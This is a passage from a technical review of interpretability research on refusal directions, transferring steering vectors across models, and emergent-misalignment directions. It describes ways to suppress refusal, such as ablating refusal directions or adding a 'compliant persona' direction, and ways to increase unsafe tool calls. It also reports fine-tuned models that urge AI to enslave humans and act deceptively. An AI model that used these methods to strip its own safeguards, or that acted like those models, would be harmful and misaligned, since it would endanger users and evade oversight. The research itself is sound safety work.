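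Chat training might have created the missing quarter, or the base model might already represent it, but only in conversations, which the original dictionary would have seen less often. Training the dictionary further on the base model's activations from the same conversations would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The features also suggest how chat training connects harm to refusal. Yeo and colleagues divided them into features for harmful content and features for refusal. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features in later layers by about half in both models, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The refusal features were most active on the template tokens after the request, and their activity fell sharply when the researchers left those tokens out. Base models don't normally see these tokens, so chat training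 probably taught the model to form the decision to refuse at those tokens.

### How training could create a single direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes a reason why safety training would concentrate refusal in one direction. During training, the model sees a harmful request and learns to raise the probability of the refusal's first token, r. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is:

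g = −w_r + Wp

The model scores token r using the vector w_r, and Wp is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If almost every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", almost every harmful request pushes activations in the same direction, whatever its topic.

To measure this concentration, Labunets uses the *stable rank*, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of a set of vectors. For the first tokens of the refusals, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, and 4 if they are split evenly among four tokens. The argument is exact only at the last layer. At earlier layers, it depends on how the gradient changes as it passes back through the network.

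Experiments on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 partly support this account. Refusal training changed activations partly along the refusal direction, and when refusal openings were more varied, the stable rank was higher and ablation had weaker effects. OLMo's published intermediate checkpoints also allow a cleaner comparison than separately trained Llama models do. The direction had a negligible effect in the base model but was effective after supervised fine-tuning, and the directions from later stages were closely aligned with the final one.

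Chat training seems to create a working refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B, and early on. This needn't conflict with the results for Gemma and Qwen, since it is a small model with different training data. This account would also help explain why the two Llama models' directions are partly interchangeable, if both teams trained on refusals with similar openings.

### Refusal and the assistant's persona

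If a base model refuses because it predicts what a polite assistant would do, chat training may work partly by making the model always play that assistant. Refusal should then depend on the model's *persona*, the character it adopts in its replies.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting activations under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions. Adding this direction to the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reduced refusal on 313 harmful prompts from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. However, over half of Llama's replies became incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and only 42% were classed as genuine compliance.

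The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction isn't just the refusal direction reversed, which would give a cosine near −1. The refusal direction was also nearly perpendicular to a direction for the default assistant persona, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06. So although refusal depends on persona, the two are distinct.

Zhong and Li also claim that persona acts in the late layers, where it affects whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restores Llama's refusal rate to 97%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 leaves it at 2%. But layer 20 is also where they add the persona direction, so the removal mostly cancels their intervention. Removal at layer 18 has no effect, as we would expect if nothing has been added yet.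 Adding the persona direction at several layers would be a better test.

They also found that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 fails to restore refusal, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 brings refusal back to 66%. This result is more informative, but they tested only chat models. The idea that chat training strengthens refusal by fixing the persona remains a hypothesis, supported mainly by the effect of the preamble on Pythia.

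### Refusing for lack of knowledge

The incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1 and Pythia suggest another possible origin of refusal. Pre-training may teach a model to decline when it doesn't know something, and chat training may extend that to harmful requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in chat models. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has a question about something fictional or unknowable, a harmful or sensitive request on the same topic, and an answerable version of each.

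The direction for each of the two kinds of refusal was the average activation for the refused versions of the prompts minus the average for the answerable versions. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. That is well above the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between their categories of refusal, perhaps because the prompts here share topics and wording.

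A probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

This could help explain the failures of forward transfer. If a base model's refusals are mostly of the "I don't know how" kind, a direction extracted from them would probably miss much of what distinguishes harmful requests in a chat model. A direction from the chat model's safety refusals would work better in the base model. This is an extrapolation, because Son and colleagues didn't test base models or transfer interventions between the two kinds of refusal. Three of their six models had extra training on both kinds, and each had a slightly lower peak cosine than the original chat model, so more refusal training may make the two kinds more distinct.

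### Drift during later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune chat models again for particular tasks, which can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. A refusal direction extracted before this training may no longer match the one in the fine-tuned model. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction drifted substantially in all three models studied and changed most early in training, for example during the first pass through the data.

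Refusal could weaken even if the direction stayed fixed, because fine-tuning might instead move harmful requests away from the region where the model refuses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) separates these possibilities by estimating a set of k perpendicular refusal directions before and after fine-tuning. With the directions as the columns of B₀ and Bₜ, the measure of drift is:

drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\*

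The term ‖·‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two sets. Drift is 0 if both sets span the same space and 1 if the spaces are perpendicular. If drift is low but refusal has fallen, the activations have probably moved, so the old direction could still work with a new threshold, as the English direction can in some low-resource languages.

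Directions can also remain effective after extensive training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that builds several refusal directions at successive stages. In the final models, four to six of the directions found during training still reduced compliance with benign requests to below 80% when added, and two or three reduced it to below 10%.

It isn't clear that preserving the direction preserves safety. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, then German summaries, then science questions, and repeated this in other orders. Without safeguards, both models gave more harmful answers after the fine-tuning than before it.

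They compared two safeguards that each mix 500 safety examples into a task's 5,000 training examples. *Supervised replay* trains the model on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to benign ones. *Distillation* trains it to keep the original model's predictions on the same examples. In Mistral, replay left the rate of harmful answers 51 percentage points below the original model's, but raised refusals of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones by 53 points. Distillation changed each rate by only about 5 points.

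Distillation kept Mistral's refusal direction closer to the original than replay did, but replay led to far fewer harmful answers. A high cosine similarity with the original direction mainly indicated that the model still behaved like the original, including by answering harmful requests that the original answered. In Llama, most refusals after replay persisted even after ablating a direction newly extracted from the fine-tuned model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always extracted directions at the same layer and token, so the mechanism may have moved to another layer or spread over several directions. A developer who looked only at that direction would underestimate how firmly the retrained Llama refuses.

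## Across model sizes and model families

The base and chat versions of a model share coordinates, but separately trained models don't, even if they come from the same company. For refusal directions, *recurrence*, where the same method finds a working direction in each new model, is therefore different from *portability*, where a direction found in one model works in another. Only portability would let a developer avoid repeating the search for every model.

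### Thirteen models with thirteen directions

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The developers had aligned the Gemma and Llama models with preference training and the Qwen and Yi models with ordinary fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that safety training tends to produce a refusal direction. But the researchers tested each direction only in the model it came from, so they didn't show whether Gemma's direction, for example, would have any effect in Llama.

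The effect of ablating a model's own refusal direction also varied between models. On 159 harmful requests, ablation led to harmful answers 78% to 84% of the time in three Qwen models. In Llama 2 the figures were 23% (7B), 7% (13B) and 4% (70B) with the default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Without that prompt they rose to 80%, 61% and 63%. A transferred vector may therefore have a weak effect because of the target model, so the fair comparison is with the target's own direction under the same conditions.

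### Why a vector can't simply be copied

Models of different sizes usually differ in how many numbers they use to represent each token and in how many layers they have. The 8B version of Llama 3.1, for example, has 32 layers, and the 70B version has 80.

Even models of the same size may use different coordinates for the same direction, because the coordinates have no fixed meaning. If we rotated all of a model's activations and adjusted the weights that read and write them to match, every direction would have new coordinates, but the model's answers would stay the same, setting aside details of how it normalises activations. Training starts from random weights, so we wouldn't expect two separately trained models to end up with the same coordinates.

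Versions of a single model are the exception, and Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured how well vectors transfer between them. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, rewarding correct answers to maths problems and leaving the model's own weights fixed. Then they swapped the vectors, without any map, between the base, chat and maths-trained versions of the same model. In the table, 1 means the borrowed vectors improved maths scores as much as the recipient's own vectors did, and 0 means no improvement.

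| Vectors from → used in | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → chat | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Chat → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Maths → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Chat → maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths → chat | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 swaps helped, typically about a third as much as the recipient model's own vectors did. In all three groups, base vectors worked better in the chat model than chat vectors did in the base model. Refusal directions in Gemma showed the opposite pattern. The measurement scale may be part of the reason, since the same improvement gets a lower score in a model with more room to improve.

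These swaps had no random-vector control, but that matters less here than in refusal experiments, because a vector that merely damages a model won't raise its maths scores. A bigger worry is that the vectors may do something simple. In the maths version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a vector trained only for the last layer mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Appending that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit. Versions of one model share a vocabulary, so an effect like this could transfer without any deeper similarity in how they reason.

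### Learning a map between two models

For models of different sizes, researchers have to learn an activation map. They run the same n prompts through both models, record an activation from each, and subtract each model's average. Let the columns of A be the source activations and the columns of B the target activations for the same prompts. *Ridge regression* chooses the matrix W that best predicts one from the other:

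W = argmin ‖WA − B‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which stops the map from fitting noise when there are few prompts compared with the number of coordinates. Setting the derivative to zero gives (WA − B)Aᵀ + λW = 0, and therefore:

W = BAᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹

To map a whole activation x, we also need an offset b to account for the averages:

f(x) = Wx + b, where b = (target average) − W(source average)

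When the map between models is f(x) = Wx + b, only W should be applied to a refusal direction. The direction r is the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, so mapping both averages and subtracting cancels b and gives Wr. Similarly, if we add v to a source activation x, the matching change in the target is f(x + v) − f(x) = Wv.

If the source coordinates are uncorrelated, the penalty shrinks the weight on each one to a fraction s/(s + λ) of its unpenalized value, where s is that coordinate's sum of squares over the training prompts. Harmless prompts may vary very little along a refusal direction, and a map trained on them would then put little weight on that direction.

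### An example from three coordinates to two

Four harmless prompts give these activations, with the averages already subtracted:

| Prompt | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0.25) | (1, 1.5) |
| 2 | (1, −1, −0.25) | (1, −1.5) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, −0.25) | (−1, 0.5) |
| 4 | (−1, −1, 0.25) | (−1, −0.5) |

Without a penalty, regression recovers the exact relationship. The target's first coordinate equals the source's first, and the target's second equals the source's second plus twice the source's third. If the source's refusal direction is (1, 0, 1), it maps to (1, 2) in the target.

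With λ = 1, the sums of squares for the three source coordinates are 4, 4 and 0.25, so the penalty keeps 80% of each weight on the first two coordinates and only 20% on the third. The refusal direction now maps to (0.8, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct answer. Most of it lies along the wrong coordinate because the harmless prompts barely used the third source coordinate, which matters most for refusal.

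Wrongly adding an offset to a direction can do more damage. If b = (5, −3), the exact map would turn the refusal direction into (1, 2) + (5, −3) = (6, −1). The result has a cosine of 0.29 with the correct direction, (1, 2), and 0.93 with b. Even a source vector of zero would become (5, −3).

A map to fewer coordinates must also lose information. Here the source direction (0, 2, −1) maps to zero, so if refusal depended on that direction, the map would carry none of it to the target. A map from a small model to a large one can preserve all the information, but it reaches only part of the larger space.

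### Matching the layers

Researchers must also decide which layers to pair. The usual rule is *relative depth*, which pairs layer 16 of 32 with layer 40 of 80. Another rule pairs layers that are the same distance from the output. Either rule can pair very poorly matched layers for refusal. Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B have the same number of layers, so both rules pair layers at the same depth, but the two models' refusal directions came from very different depths. Other layers may work too, but assuming that layers at the same depth have the same function in both models would be risky.

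In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned from data how to pair the layers of two models. Their method predicts each layer of the target model from a weighted average of all the source model's layers. A small network computes the weights for each prompt, and a map shared by all layers then converts the average into the target's coordinates. They trained the method on LIMA, a set of about a thousand general conversations, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

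The learned weights roughly followed relative depth, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the closest real target activation came from the same prompt. When mapping from smaller to larger models, 81% of predictions were correct, compared with 69% when they used relative-depth pairing and left the rest of the method unchanged. Keeping only the most heavily weighted source layers also made predictions worse, but this is weaker evidence because the map was trained with all the layers and not retrained after some were removed.

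### Random vectors and the map

When a map W carries a refusal direction from a source model to a target model, the random vectors used as a control should go through W too. W's output falls mostly in directions along which the target's activations vary a lot, and the target may respond more strongly to any change in those directions. A random vector drawn directly in the target lies mostly outside them, so it is too weak a control. A fair test draws random vectors in the source, maps them with W, and rescales them to the length of the mapped refusal direction. If they change refusal just as much as that direction does, the effect comes from the map and not from the direction.

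### Refusal from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that models trained on similar data with the same tokenizer have linearly related activations. They trained maps between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on general text, and in one version a third of the data was chat. To get a refusal direction, they contrasted 128 AdvBench requests with 128 Alpaca requests. They then looked for a layer in each model where steering worked, and mapped between those two layers.

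The mapped vector reportedly reduced refusal as well as the target model's own vector, whether it came from the smaller model or the larger one. However, each average was based on only 15 samples. If about half the answers are harmful, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points either way, so this test could miss a considerable difference between the two vectors.

The steering experiments did not include a random vector for comparison, so they don't show that the refusal direction worked better than another vector sent through the same map would have. Simple damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the result, because GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmful and would presumably have counted a garbled answer as harmless.

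Bello and colleagues also added the map's offset to the steering vector, although the derivation above shows that it should be left out. The effect of including it depends on the offset's length. A simple check would be to steer with the offset alone, which is what their formula gives when the source vector is zero.

Their other evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than they claim. They took sparse-autoencoder dictionaries of 16,384 features for each model and used a linear map to predict the smaller model's features from the larger one's. They call the result strong evidence because the remaining error was about 114, far lower than for random matrices. But if each feature has length 1, as is usual for these dictionaries, the whole matrix has length √16,384 = 128. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 coordinates, so a regression on unrelated data would remove about 3,584/16,384 = 22% of the squared length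 by chance and leave an error of 128 × √0.78 ≈ 113. So the fit is about as good as chance. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. A better fit would be surprising, because the two dictionaries list their features in unrelated orders.

They also steered Gemma 9B on multiple-choice questions about its own behaviour, once with its own vectors and once with mapped ones. The model's preferences between answers were highly correlated across the two runs. But both runs used the same model, which already prefers some answers to others, so the correlation would be perfect even without steering. Comparing how each vector changed the preferences would be more informative.

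*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, is less favourable to linear maps. Oozeer's team mainly used a non-linear map and, according to Bello and colleagues, had mixed or negative results with affine maps (a matrix plus an offset). Oozeer's team also trained their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors.

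Training the map on the same harmful and harmless prompts used to compute the direction makes transfer easier to achieve but harder to interpret. A map that fits those prompts well will send the source model's difference in means close to the target's own difference in means, so the researcher has indirectly extracted the target's direction from the target's own activations. A map trained only on general or harmless text is a stricter test of whether the direction transfers.

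### Unsafe tool calls in models of up to 70 billion parameters

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, ran a stricter test of this kind on newer and larger models. They studied unsafe tool calls rather than refusals in text, because a model can refuse in words and still call a tool that carries out the request. For each harmful request, such as filtering out job candidates who went to public schools, they measured how often a small model's answers included an unsafe call. They weighted the model's activations by those rates to get a direction associated with unsafe calls. Adding this direction should produce more unsafe calls, and subtracting it should produce fewer.

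The researchers fitted the maps on 1,024 harmless prompts and chose the settings using separate harmless prompts. They compressed each model's activations to 256 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and used ridge regression to map between the compressed activations. They dropped the offset when mapping a direction. For each model, they chose the layer where a probe best predicted unsafe calls.

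The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers with unsafe calls, over 800 answers per condition. "Own" is a direction extracted from the larger model itself.

| Source → target | Added, mapped | Added, own | Subtracted, mapped | Subtracted, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9B → 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8B → 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 | −2.8 |
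| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 | −29.9 |

The Llama row shows the clearest success. Subtracting the mapped direction cut unsafe calls in the 70B model from 48% to 13% and left its accuracy on harmless tool tasks unchanged. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends on the judge. It was 39 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge but only 12 with Grok 4.5, and the two disagreed on 59% of the calls they judged.

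The differences between the mapped directions and the models' own directions are hard to interpret because the researchers chose each direction's strength separately. When they subtracted both at the same strength in Ministral, the larger model's own direction did better than the mapped one (−10.5 points versus −7.7). In Qwen, they added the mapped direction at twice the strength of the model's own. Qwen 27B also makes very few unsafe calls, which probably left too few examples to estimate its own direction well.

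A map's prediction error is a poor guide to how well a direction will work, though the differences in strength again make comparison difficult. The 256 components captured only 24% of the squared length of the Qwen direction, the lowest share of the three models, yet Qwen had by far the largest effect. They captured 59% in Ministral, which had the smallest effect.

### Controls for the tool-call directions

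Bonás and colleagues tested three random vectors of the same length in each larger model, and none changed the rate of unsafe calls by more than 1.6 points. However, they appear to have drawn these vectors directly in the larger model, while the mapped direction lies entirely within 256 components. Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 coordinates, so a random vector would have only about 3% of its squared length within those components. The result rules out the idea that any push of this size causes unsafe calls, but it's still possible that any push within those components does.

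Another of their controls makes this a real concern. They shuffled the labels showing which requests had led to unsafe calls, then computed a direction as before. In Llama 70B, adding this direction increased unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the mapped direction. Subtracting it reduced them by 17.6 points, half as much as subtracting the mapped direction. In Qwen 27B, the shuffled direction produced no unsafe calls. They tried only one shuffle per model, so the Llama result could be due to chance. Still, it makes the mapped direction's increase in Llama poor evidence that information about unsafe behaviour crossed between the models, though the reduction is better evidence.

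It is also unclear what the direction represents. When the researchers changed the label "unsafe call" to "any tool call", the new directions in the three smaller models had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals. All the requests were harmful, so most calls that acted on them would be unsafe, and these data can't separate a tendency to comply with harmful requests from a general tendency to use tools. However, subtracting the direction didn't change Llama 70B's accuracy on harmless tasks that require a tool, which suggests that the subtraction doesn't just suppress tool use.

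The layer tested in Llama 70B raises a similar question, because it is the second to last of 80, and Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of layers from their search. A direction this late in the network could work by changing the probability of the first tokens of a tool call. Repeating the test at a middle layer would show whether anything more general transfers.

### Refusal across families

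Sudakov and colleagues tested refusal directions on all 42 of their model pairs, including those from different families. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, transferred directions weakened refusal more with the learned layer map than with any other mapping method. Mapping layers by relative depth came second. The learned maps came from general conversations, so their success didn't depend on training them on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

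The refusal results are hard to use as evidence about transfer between families because they are averages over all the pairs. A strong effect between Llama models could hide a weak one between Llama and Gemma. In the tests of prediction accuracy, the learned map had its largest advantage over relative depth on pairs from different families, but pairs involving Gemma did worse than the rest. The main comparison for refusal included other maps, no steering and the model's native vector, but not random vectors sent through the same map. It therefore shows that the choice of map matters, but not how much of the effect is specific to the refusal direction.

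They also tested whether one model's probe works on another model's activations, using probes that detect when a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. When they mapped a smaller model's activations into a larger one and applied the larger model's probe, the AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for relative depth. A score of 0.69 is better than chance but far from reliable. Some of the probe's performance may come from recognising difficult questions, which both models would tend to get wrong.

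All the models in these mapping studies are dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Sarvam-30B, adding a vector could also change which experts process a token. If it does, a map that predicts activations well might still fail to transfer an intervention. Measuring how often steering changes the chosen experts would show whether this happens.

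## Misalignment directions across fine-tunes and models

Every chat model is trained to refuse, but a misalignment direction comes from a model fine-tuned on bad examples, so it could depend on those examples as well as on the model. "Transfer" can also mean two things here. Misaligned *behaviour* transfers when a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice also gives harmful answers to questions about politics or questions in Hindi. A misalignment *direction* transfers when a vector extracted from one fine-tuned model changes the answers of another. The behaviour could spread widely even if every fine-tuned model produced it through a different direction.

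### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In a typical training example, the user asks for the missing part of a script that fetches data from a company web address, and the model's code checks the address with a pattern that is slightly too loose. Afterwards, the models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, even on prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment* that even a misaligned model sometimes gives ordinary, harmless answers.

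Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refuse explicit harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests do so, but without the same broad misalignment. So emergent misalignment isn't just a loss of refusal, and a misalignment direction may not transfer the way refusal directions do.

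Much of the later work uses three datasets of bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues. In one financial example, a user wants to open a savings account for a child's education, and the answer recommends cryptocurrencies instead.

Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model a set of open questions and having another model score each answer for alignment and coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that are coherent but misaligned. Studies differ in their questions and score cut-offs, so a rate of 5% in one study and 30% in another may not reflect a real difference between the models.

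### Extracting a misalignment direction

Because a misaligned model gives both kinds of answer, researchers can contrast them. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then average over the answers of each kind and subtract:

v = mean(misaligned answers) − mean(aligned answers)

A refusal direction is usually computed from activations at the last few tokens before the reply. Here, the misalignment direction is computed from activations averaged over the reply, since misalignment shows up in the content of a whole answer.

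The subtraction again keeps any other difference between the two sets. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models fine-tuned on insecure code give answers that are more harmful and more code-like. If the misaligned answers contain more code than the aligned ones, v will partly be a direction for code.

### Fine-tunes of the same model on different data

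In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that different fine-tunes produce much the same misalignment direction. They found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions from models misaligned by different datasets. They also used a direction from one fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model to remove misaligned behaviour from others with different training configurations. Syed (2026) tried to extend this result to other model families in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*.

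Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reproduced the high similarity for some datasets but not others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and compared the directions at every layer. "Aesthetic" is a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. "As code" means the same content rewritten as programming tasks.

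| Model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical, financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | financial, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | medical, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | medical, aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical, medical as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | medical, aesthetic as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

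The format of the training data seems to affect the misalignment direction more than the subject does. Medical advice and musical taste are very different subjects, but both datasets consist of ordinary chat, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.80. When the medical content stays the same and only the format changes, the similarity falls to 0.46.

If each direction is the sum of a shared misalignment vector of length 1 and a dataset-specific vector of length b, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between two directions is 1/(1 + b²). A cosine of 0.8 means b = 0.5, so the shared part is twice as long as the specific part. At 0.46 the two parts are about equally long, and at 0.18 the specific part is about twice as long as the shared one. A negative cosine is impossible under these assumptions. Either those two fine-tunes share no misalignment vector,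 or their specific parts point in opposing directions and outweigh it, as they might if one direction promotes code and the other promotes prose.

### Removing one fine-tune's direction from another

Li and colleagues then ran a causal test on the Olmo model they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Without intervention, 4.48% of its answers were both misaligned and coherent. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code fine-tune raised it to 15.28%.

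In the medical data, people ask for advice and get confident, harmful answers, such as a false claim that a new exercise routine disqualifies someone from donating blood. The insecure-code data consist of templates for the model to complete. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing one barely changes the other. That would explain why ablating the insecure-code direction didn't reduce misalignment, but not why misalignment more than tripled.

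One possible explanation is that setting a component to zero isn't neutral, a problem that may also have affected the Bashkir direction. If the medical model's answers normally score well below zero along the insecure-code direction because they contain no code, ablating the direction raises that score to zero, which has the same effect as adding the direction. In that case, the insecure-code direction does affect misalignment in the medical model, and subtracting it might reduce that misalignment. Another possibility is that ablating almost any direction at that layer weakens the model's remaining alignment. Ablating random vectors would distinguish between these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so.

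The result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that one vector can repair every fine-tune. A developer who found a misalignment direction in one fine-tune and removed it from another could have made the second model worse. But the result comes from a single pair of datasets in one model, and it doesn't contradict Soligo and colleagues' success with other pairs.

### Topic, task and distance from the training data

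The results in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) may explain why the three advice datasets produce such similar directions. The researchers built 12 datasets, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one dataset and tested it on all the others. Misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, while a change of topic made little difference. By this measure, the medical, financial and sports advice datasets are nearly one dataset, because the prompts in all three ask for advice. However, the researchers measured behaviour in this experiment and didn't compare directions, so the link to the cosines is an inference.

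Format also affects how much misalignment fine-tuning produces. Li and colleagues compared advice and code versions of the same content and found that the code versions produced less misalignment in every model and dataset, with an average drop of 52.5%. A weakly misaligned model gives fewer misaligned answers to average when estimating the direction, so some of the low cosines could come from noise, just as the few refusals in Tajik may give a poor estimate of the refusal direction.

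Li and colleagues could also predict which prompts would get harmful answers. They took 822 prompts from real users that left room for a harmful answer, and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning. Closer prompts got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because they correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer with the best result. Zhang and colleagues worked with individual prompts, and found that activations from before the fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards.

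The two findings rule out a model that becomes equally bad on all prompts, but they are consistent with a shared direction. Fine-tuning might move every prompt along the same vector but move those near the training data further.

Even within one model, the score along the misalignment direction doesn't always track how harmful the model's answers are. Li and colleagues reworded eight standard questions or added random tokens to the end, which changed how harmful the answers were. They then checked whether the score changed accordingly, and found correlations from −0.06 to 0.69 across three models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the model's internal representations drifted back and forth during training, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less, and suggests that part of the observed misalignment may reflect surface features of the data and the evaluation.

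### Shared attention heads

Two fine-tunes can have similar directions but produce them in different parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared *attention heads*, the components of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the three advice datasets. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, the misalignment rates were 26.8% for the medical fine-tune, 34.5% for the financial one and 27.3% for the sports one.

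The researchers extracted a misalignment direction from each of the three fine-tuned models at layer 23 of 36. They then ran the original model on the same prompts, replaced the output of one attention head with that head's output in the fine-tuned model, and measured how much the activation at layer 23 turned towards the misalignment direction. They did this for each of the 368 heads in earlier layers. Three heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three models.

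Three random top-five lists drawn from 368 heads would almost never have even one head in common, so chance is unlikely to explain the overlap. But the overlap may not be specific to misalignment, because all three models started from the same weights and some heads may respond to almost any fine-tuning on advice. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a benign model on good medical advice. Ranking its heads in the same way would show whether the overlap has anything to do with misalignment, but they report only that restoring the medical model's five heads hardly changed the benign model's preference between good and bad answers.

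The causal test is more persuasive. As each misaligned model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those the original model would have produced.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

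The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers, and replacing the top five worked better than replacing any of those sets. Coherence didn't fall. This test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the rates before replacement are higher than in the larger test and the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Random heads may also be too weak a comparison, since fine-tuning may have changed them less than the top five. A stricter control would replace other heads that had changed just as much.

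Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another. They measured how strongly each model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one, and compared this with its preference when those heads had their original outputs. The transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads, which suggests that the heads function similarly in all three models. But the medical model wrote all the fixed answers, and Haseeb and Tahir didn't test the transplants on replies the models generated freely.

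This strengthens the case that fine-tunes on different advice datasets converge, even on particular components. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) describes a related convergence in the weights. Neither result settles the dispute with Li and colleagues. That would require tracing the heads in an insecure-code fine-tune of the same model to see whether the same three appear.

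### Mapped directions between four model families

Syed asked whether a misalignment direction can cross from one model family to another. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B on the same insecure code. His direction differs from the usual one. He ran the same 115 prompts through each model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted the averages at the last token of the prompt:

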